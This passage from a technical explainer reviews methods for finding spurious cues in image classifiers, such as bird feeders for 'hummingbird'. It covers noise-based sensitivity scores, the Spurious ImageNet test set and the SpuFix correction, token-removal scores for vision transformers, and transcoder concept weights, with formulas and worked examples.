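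In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This count is generous because it compares the spurious feature where noise did the most damage with the core feature where it did the least. When a class has several redundant core features, such as a bird's head, wing and tail, at least one is likely to matter little on its own.

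The 2022 version avoids this by adding noise either to all the core features together or to everything else, in the same pictures. Core accuracy is the accuracy with noise on everything else, and spurious accuracy is the accuracy with noise on the core features. A network that tolerates noise well scores highly on both, which makes the difference small whatever it relies on. Singla and colleagues therefore divide the difference by the largest value it could have:

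$$\mathrm{RCS}=\frac{a_C-a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

Here $a_C$ is core accuracy, $a_S$ is spurious accuracy and $\bar a$ is their average. A network with accuracies of 80% and 40% gets 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. One with 95% and 85% also gets 0.5, because with an average of 90% the two accuracies can differ by at most 20 points.

They calculated this score for 42 networks. It averaged 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for vision transformers, a newer design that processes a picture as a set of patches. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 were only 0.4 points apart in accuracy on clean pictures but 9.2 points apart in core accuracy. Adversarial training lowered the score of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. The network that supplied the neurons for the project had such training, so it may depend on surroundings more than the networks people normally use.

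The score is adapted from *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022), which used outlines drawn by people on about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten broad classes. For ships and birds, noise in the background often did more harm than noise on the object. Grad-CAM heatmaps overlapped with the objects to a similar extent for all the networks, even though the networks differed greatly in the noise test. This is another reason to doubt that heatmaps track what a network has learned.

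Moayeri and colleagues also tried seven noise levels, from about 0.12 to 0.82. As the noise increased, transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object, while ResNets hardly changed. The transformers' low scores at a noise level of 0.25 might therefore not hold at higher levels. Transformers also performed well when a uniform grey replaced the background.

Singla and colleagues then used the outlines to train better networks. They added noise outside the core features in a random half of the training batches, and penalized the network when its error was sensitive to pixels in that region. The two changes together raised core accuracy from 52.0% to 63.9% and ordinary accuracy from 74.4% to 75.0%. The penalty alone, which works on a kind of heatmap, added only 2.4 points to core accuracy. But training and testing used the same kind of noise in much the same places, so the networks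 may have learned to tolerate noisy backgrounds without depending less on clean ones. Testing them on objects pasted onto new backgrounds would help settle this.

### Cues that trigger a label on their own

A classifier may use a bird feeder as evidence for "hummingbird" without giving that label to an empty feeder. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) looks for more serious cases, where a spurious feature is enough to produce the label even when the object itself is absent. The paper calls such features harmful.

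They also used a robust ResNet-50, but examined combinations of neurons instead of single ones. For a given class, they multiply each neuron's value by its weight to get its contribution to the score, and subtract the average contribution over the class's training pictures. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these contributions vary most from picture to picture. The part of the score due to direction $l$ is:

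$$\alpha_l(x)=\langle \mathbf 1,v_l\rangle\,\langle \psi(x)-\bar\psi,\;v_l\rangle$$

Here $\psi(x)$ lists the neurons' contributions for picture $x$, $\bar\psi$ is the average list, $v_l$ is the direction, and $\langle \mathbf 1,v_l\rangle$ is the sum of the direction's entries. The class's score is the sum of $\alpha_l$ over all directions, plus a constant.

In a toy network with two neurons, the neurons contribute 2 and 1 to the "hummingbird" score on average. In a picture with a feeder they each contribute 5, which is 3 and 4 above average, so the score rises by 7. If the feeder direction is (0.6, 0.8), the first factor is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and the second is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Their product is 7, so the feeder accounts for the entire rise.

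For each of the 128 strongest directions, Neuhaus and colleagues generated an image by altering a plain grey one to increase $\alpha_l$. They kept the ten directions whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. For one "hummingbird" direction, the generated image showed a feeder and no bird. A feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images, and another 15% contain part of one.

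A machine-learning researcher looked at each direction's generated image, the five training pictures with the highest $\alpha_l$, and the Grad-CAM heatmaps. A direction counted as spurious only if all three pointed to something other than the class object. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. A second person then removed doubtful cases, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

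For their main test, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the 9 million photographs of Open Images by $\alpha_l$ and looked for pictures that contained the cue but not the object. They found 77 pictures without a hummingbird that the robust network and three ordinary ones all labelled "hummingbird". Many showed red flowers, which hummingbird feeders imitate, so the team added pictures of feeders from Flickr. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the networks still labelled these pictures "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

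This test gives stronger evidence than adding noise or grey boxes, because the photographs are unaltered. It also detects a problem that ImageNet's own test set would miss, since feeders appear there only with hummingbirds. But it finds only cues that are enough on their own to produce the label. The tennis racket classifier missed most rackets without a player, yet it would nearly pass this test because it seldom reported a racket for a person alone.

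The stricter definition partly explains why Neuhaus and colleagues report fewer features than the 630 in Salient ImageNet. But their shorter list also includes features that the longer one lacks. They built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, from 100 of their features, each for a different class. Salient ImageNet has no spurious feature for 46 of those classes, including "hummingbird" and "freight car", probably because it ranks neurons by their average contribution. A neuron that adds 4 points to the score in the 15% of pictures with a feeder averages only 0.6, so it ranks below one that adds 1 point in every picture. Principal component analysis is designed to capture variation, so it is better at finding cues that appear in a minority of pictures.

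### Subtracting the cue from the score

Because the score is a sum, removing a known cue takes only a subtraction. Neuhaus and colleagues' repair, SpuFix, subtracts $\alpha_l$ whenever it is positive:

$$f^{\text{fixed}}(x)=f(x)-\sum_{l\in S}\max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\}$$

Here $f$ is the class's original score and $S$ is the set of its spurious directions. In the toy example, the "hummingbird" score falls by 7. A picture without a feeder has a negative $\alpha_l$ and keeps its score. To repair a different network, they find the direction in its last layer that varies most closely with the robust network's $\alpha_l$ over the training pictures, so they need no new labels or training.

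They measured the effect on Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs of each cue without its object. For each class, they calculated how well a network separates test pictures of the class from cue-only pictures, using AUROC, as with the cat and dog networks. The score is the average over the 100 classes. A network that ignores the cues should score close to 1.

| Network and training data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Score before | Score after |
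|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50, ImageNet | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5, ImageNet | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, larger ImageNet first | 87.0% | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| EVA-G, other large collections first | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The repair helps the robust network a great deal and the others only a little, perhaps because their directions are approximate copies. It reduces accuracy very little, so there is little reason not to use it. Prior training on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, helps ConvNeXt-L much more. That version has separate classes for bird feeders and flags, so a network can learn to recognize a feeder as its own class. Even so, "flagpole" and "bookshop" remain badly affected.

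The scores are less suitable for ranking networks, because Neuhaus and colleagues accepted a photograph only if at least two of four networks had mislabelled it. One of the four was a smaller ConvNeXt, so the test may be unusually hard for ConvNeXt-L. An ordinary ResNet-50, which was not among the four, scored 0.851 although it is less accurate than ConvNeXt-L.

### Removing patches one at a time

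Vision transformers allow a different kind of removal. The standard model cuts a picture into 196 square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Since it can process any number of tokens, a researcher can simply leave one out, without putting a grey box in its place. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, leave out each token in turn and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. They then compare the falls outside and inside the box that people have drawn around the object:

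$$\text{A-TSI}=\frac{\frac{1}{n_{\text{out}}}\sum_{i\in \text{out}}z_i}{\frac{1}{n_{\text{in}}}\sum_{i\in \text{in}}z_i},\qquad \text{M-TSI}=\frac{\max_{i\in \text{out}}z_i}{\max_{i\in \text{in}}z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the drop in probability when token $i$ is missing, and $n_{\text{out}}$ and $n_{\text{in}}$ are the numbers of tokens outside and inside the box. The first score compares averages, and the second compares the single most influential token on each side. A value above 1 means the surroundings have more influence.

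Suppose an object covers 40 tokens, with an average fall of 0.4 percentage points and a maximum of 5. The other 156 tokens have an average fall of 0.1 points and a maximum of 8, on a watermark. Dividing the outside figures by the inside ones gives an average score of 0.25 and a maximum score of 1.6, so only the maximum score gives a warning. The average score also hides how much the surroundings matter in total, since the falls outside the object add up to 15.6 points, nearly the same as the 16 inside it.

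Kang and colleagues tested three transformers of the same design on ImageNet's validation pictures, excluding about 11,000 whose bounding box fills most of the frame. One model learned from labels throughout, while the other two, DINO and MAE, first learned from pictures without labels. The table gives the average scores for the 26,317 pictures that all three classified correctly and the 12,458 that at least one got wrong.

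| Score and pictures | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, all correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Maximum, at least one wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Average, all correct | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Average, at least one wrong | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

DINO depended least on the surroundings, so training matters even when the design is the same. Kang and colleagues also conclude that networks generally rely more on the surroundings in pictures they misclassify. That is true of DINO, but the other two networks have lower average scores on the harder pictures. Their maximum scores are also lower on the harder pictures when the object covers more than 80 tokens. The formula tracks the probability of the correct class, so for a misclassified picture it measures what supported the right answer and could miss a cue that caused the wrong one.

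For all three networks, the classes with the highest maximum scores among correctly classified pictures were "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball". "Space bar" was also one of the classes with five spurious features in Salient ImageNet. But small objects get high scores almost automatically. A ping-pong ball may cover a single token, so if influence were scattered at random, the most influential token would be outside the box 99.5% of the time, compared with 49% for an object covering 100 tokens. Shuffling each picture's values and recalculating the score would provide a baseline. Kang and colleagues found other causes of high scores, including players in sports pictures and inconsistently drawn boxes, some around a few rapeseed plants and some around the whole field.

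Leaving out one token at a time underestimates the effect of large backgrounds. If a hundred tokens show the water around a drake, removing one changes very little because the other 99 provide the same evidence. The method is therefore better at detecting a classifier's reliance on small features, such as watermarks, than on large ones, such as lakes. Removing all the tokens outside the box together, and then separately all those inside, would detect both.

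Kang and colleagues compared their scores with a noise test on 4,375 pictures from 20 Salient ImageNet classes. The two methods agreed in 77% to 80% of pictures for DINO, but in only 60% to 63% for the supervised network, on whether the object or its surroundings mattered more. These figures should be compared with the agreement expected by chance, since two unrelated methods that each favoured the object in 80% of pictures would agree 68% of the time.

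Scores based on Grad-CAM were almost unrelated to those based on missing tokens. For the average score, the correlation ranged from −0.01 to 0.08 across networks and groups of pictures. Removing the 20 tokens that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered the supervised network's confidence by 11 points, while removing the 20 that the new method ranked highest lowered it by 20 points. The comparison favours the new method, which chose its tokens by removing them, but the gap is large.

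### Concepts that a network uses but seldom meets

All these methods need people to decide what belongs to the object, by voting on neurons or drawing boxes. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, aim to find spurious cues without that step. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the computations inside a vision transformer. The transcoder has a dictionary of 6,144 concepts for each layer and can use only a few at a time, which encourages each concept to stand for something recognizable, such as wheels or a grid pattern.

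An active concept adds a list of numbers to later layers, and each later concept responds to a particular list. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the weight between two concepts:

$$w_{s\to t}=\Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t}\Big\rangle$$

Here $W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l}$ is the vector that concept $s$ writes to layer $l$, and $W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$ is the vector that concept $t$ responds to. If $s$ writes (2, 1) and $t$ responds to (3, −1), the weight is their dot product, 6 − 1 = 5. The weights are fixed after training, so they describe the network in general and not its response to one picture.

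To look for spurious cues, Chen and colleagues first find the concept that contributes most to a class's score. They then collect pictures of the class from three datasets, ImageNet, LVIS and Visual Genome, and count how often every other concept is active in the same picture as that one. This sorts the concepts into groups:

| | Often active with the class | Rarely active with the class |
|---|---|---|
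| **High weight** | "Causal" | Spurious |
| **Low weight** | "Non-discriminative" | Not of interest |

For a transformer trained on ImageNet, the method flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues had already found both cues and confirmed them with real photographs, so these results are believable. However, Chen and colleagues present only these two classes for this search. Running the method on all 1,000 classes and counting how many of the 322 known features it recovers would be a much better test.

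A high weight doesn't always mean that a concept matters. Chen and colleagues warn that two concepts that are rarely active together can still have a large weight between them, because many concepts share the same channels. They correct for this by multiplying each weight by how often the two concepts are active together. When they disabled the ten most important concepts for each of 50 classes, the ImageNet transformer's accuracy fell from 70% to 44% if the concepts were ranked by corrected weights, but only to 60% if they were ranked by raw weights.

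In the raw weights, interference also appears as a high weight combined with rare joint activity, so the search can flag it as a real cue. Correcting the weights lowers them where joint activity is rare, which biases the search against the concepts it is meant to find. Disabling each flagged concept and checking whether the class's score falls would separate real cues from interference.

Chen and colleagues did disable concepts in another experiment, on the Waterbirds pictures. They disabled the concepts that a CLIP network used on only one type of background, land or water, and kept those it used on both. Accuracy rose from 48% to 71% for waterbirds on land and fell from 98% to 95% for landbirds on land. Disabling random concepts instead lowered accuracy for waterbirds on land to 22%, so the choice of concepts mattered. However, both reported groups have land backgrounds, and a change that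 merely made the network answer "waterbird" more often would also raise accuracy for waterbirds and lower it for landbirds. Results for landbirds on water could rule this out.

### What replaces the human judgement

The concept method uses frequency instead of the workers' vote. It treats a cue as spurious if the cue rarely appears with the class in "unbiased" data. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of a spurious association than "not part of the object" is, but the result depends on which pictures someone chooses for that data.

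Combining three datasets removes a bias only if the datasets don't share it. LVIS reuses COCO's photographs, and Visual Genome also draws on them. In COCO, tennis rackets almost always appear with people. If a network gave "person" a high weight for "racket", the method would class the person as causal, although people are one of the best-documented spurious cues for rackets.

The result also depends on how many pictures come from each dataset. Suppose the collection has 1,300 hummingbird pictures from ImageNet, 15% of them with a feeder, and 100 from other datasets, 5% of them with a feeder. The combined share is 14.3%, so the other datasets hardly affect it. The method would flag the feeder because it is uncommon even in ImageNet, not because it is less common elsewhere. Reporting each dataset's share separately would make the comparison clearer.

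The method can also wrongly flag a rare feature that is part of the object. If a hummingbird's spread tail is visible in 10% of pictures and the network gives it a high weight, the method would flag the tail along with the feeder. The workers who voted on neurons would not make that mistake. Someone also has to choose the cut-offs for "high" and "rare". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a person must still look at pictures to learn what each concept represents.

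*UNBOX* (2026) avoids that last step by describing in words what a classifier responds to, without access to its training data or internal values. For "baseball player", the descriptions mostly concern outdoor sports in general, which fits the classifier's tendency to confuse the class with soccer. But recognizing this as a fault still requires judging whether the descriptions match what "baseball player" means.

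Photographs of the cue alone, as in Spurious ImageNet, would distinguish the feeder from the tail, because a feeder, unlike a tail, can appear without a hummingbird. They would also show that the person is a cue for rackets if the person alone were enough to trigger the label. Someone would still have to check each photograph for a hummingbird or a racket, but that is much easier than deciding whether a cue is spurious.
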